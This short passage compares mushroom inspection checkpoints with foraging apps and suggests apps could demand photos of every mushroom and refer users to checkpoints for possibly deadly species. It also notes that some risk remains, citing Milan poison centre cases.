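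However, an inspection checkpoint needs a trained person and has opening hours, while an app is available in the woods at any time. An app could come closer to an inspection by requiring a photograph of every mushroom in the basket and sending the user to a checkpoint whenever one might be a deadly species. Some risk would remain, because the Milan poison centre's cases show that people can fall ill after eating inspected mushrooms, and an inspector can't control how long the mushrooms are left in a car afterwards.
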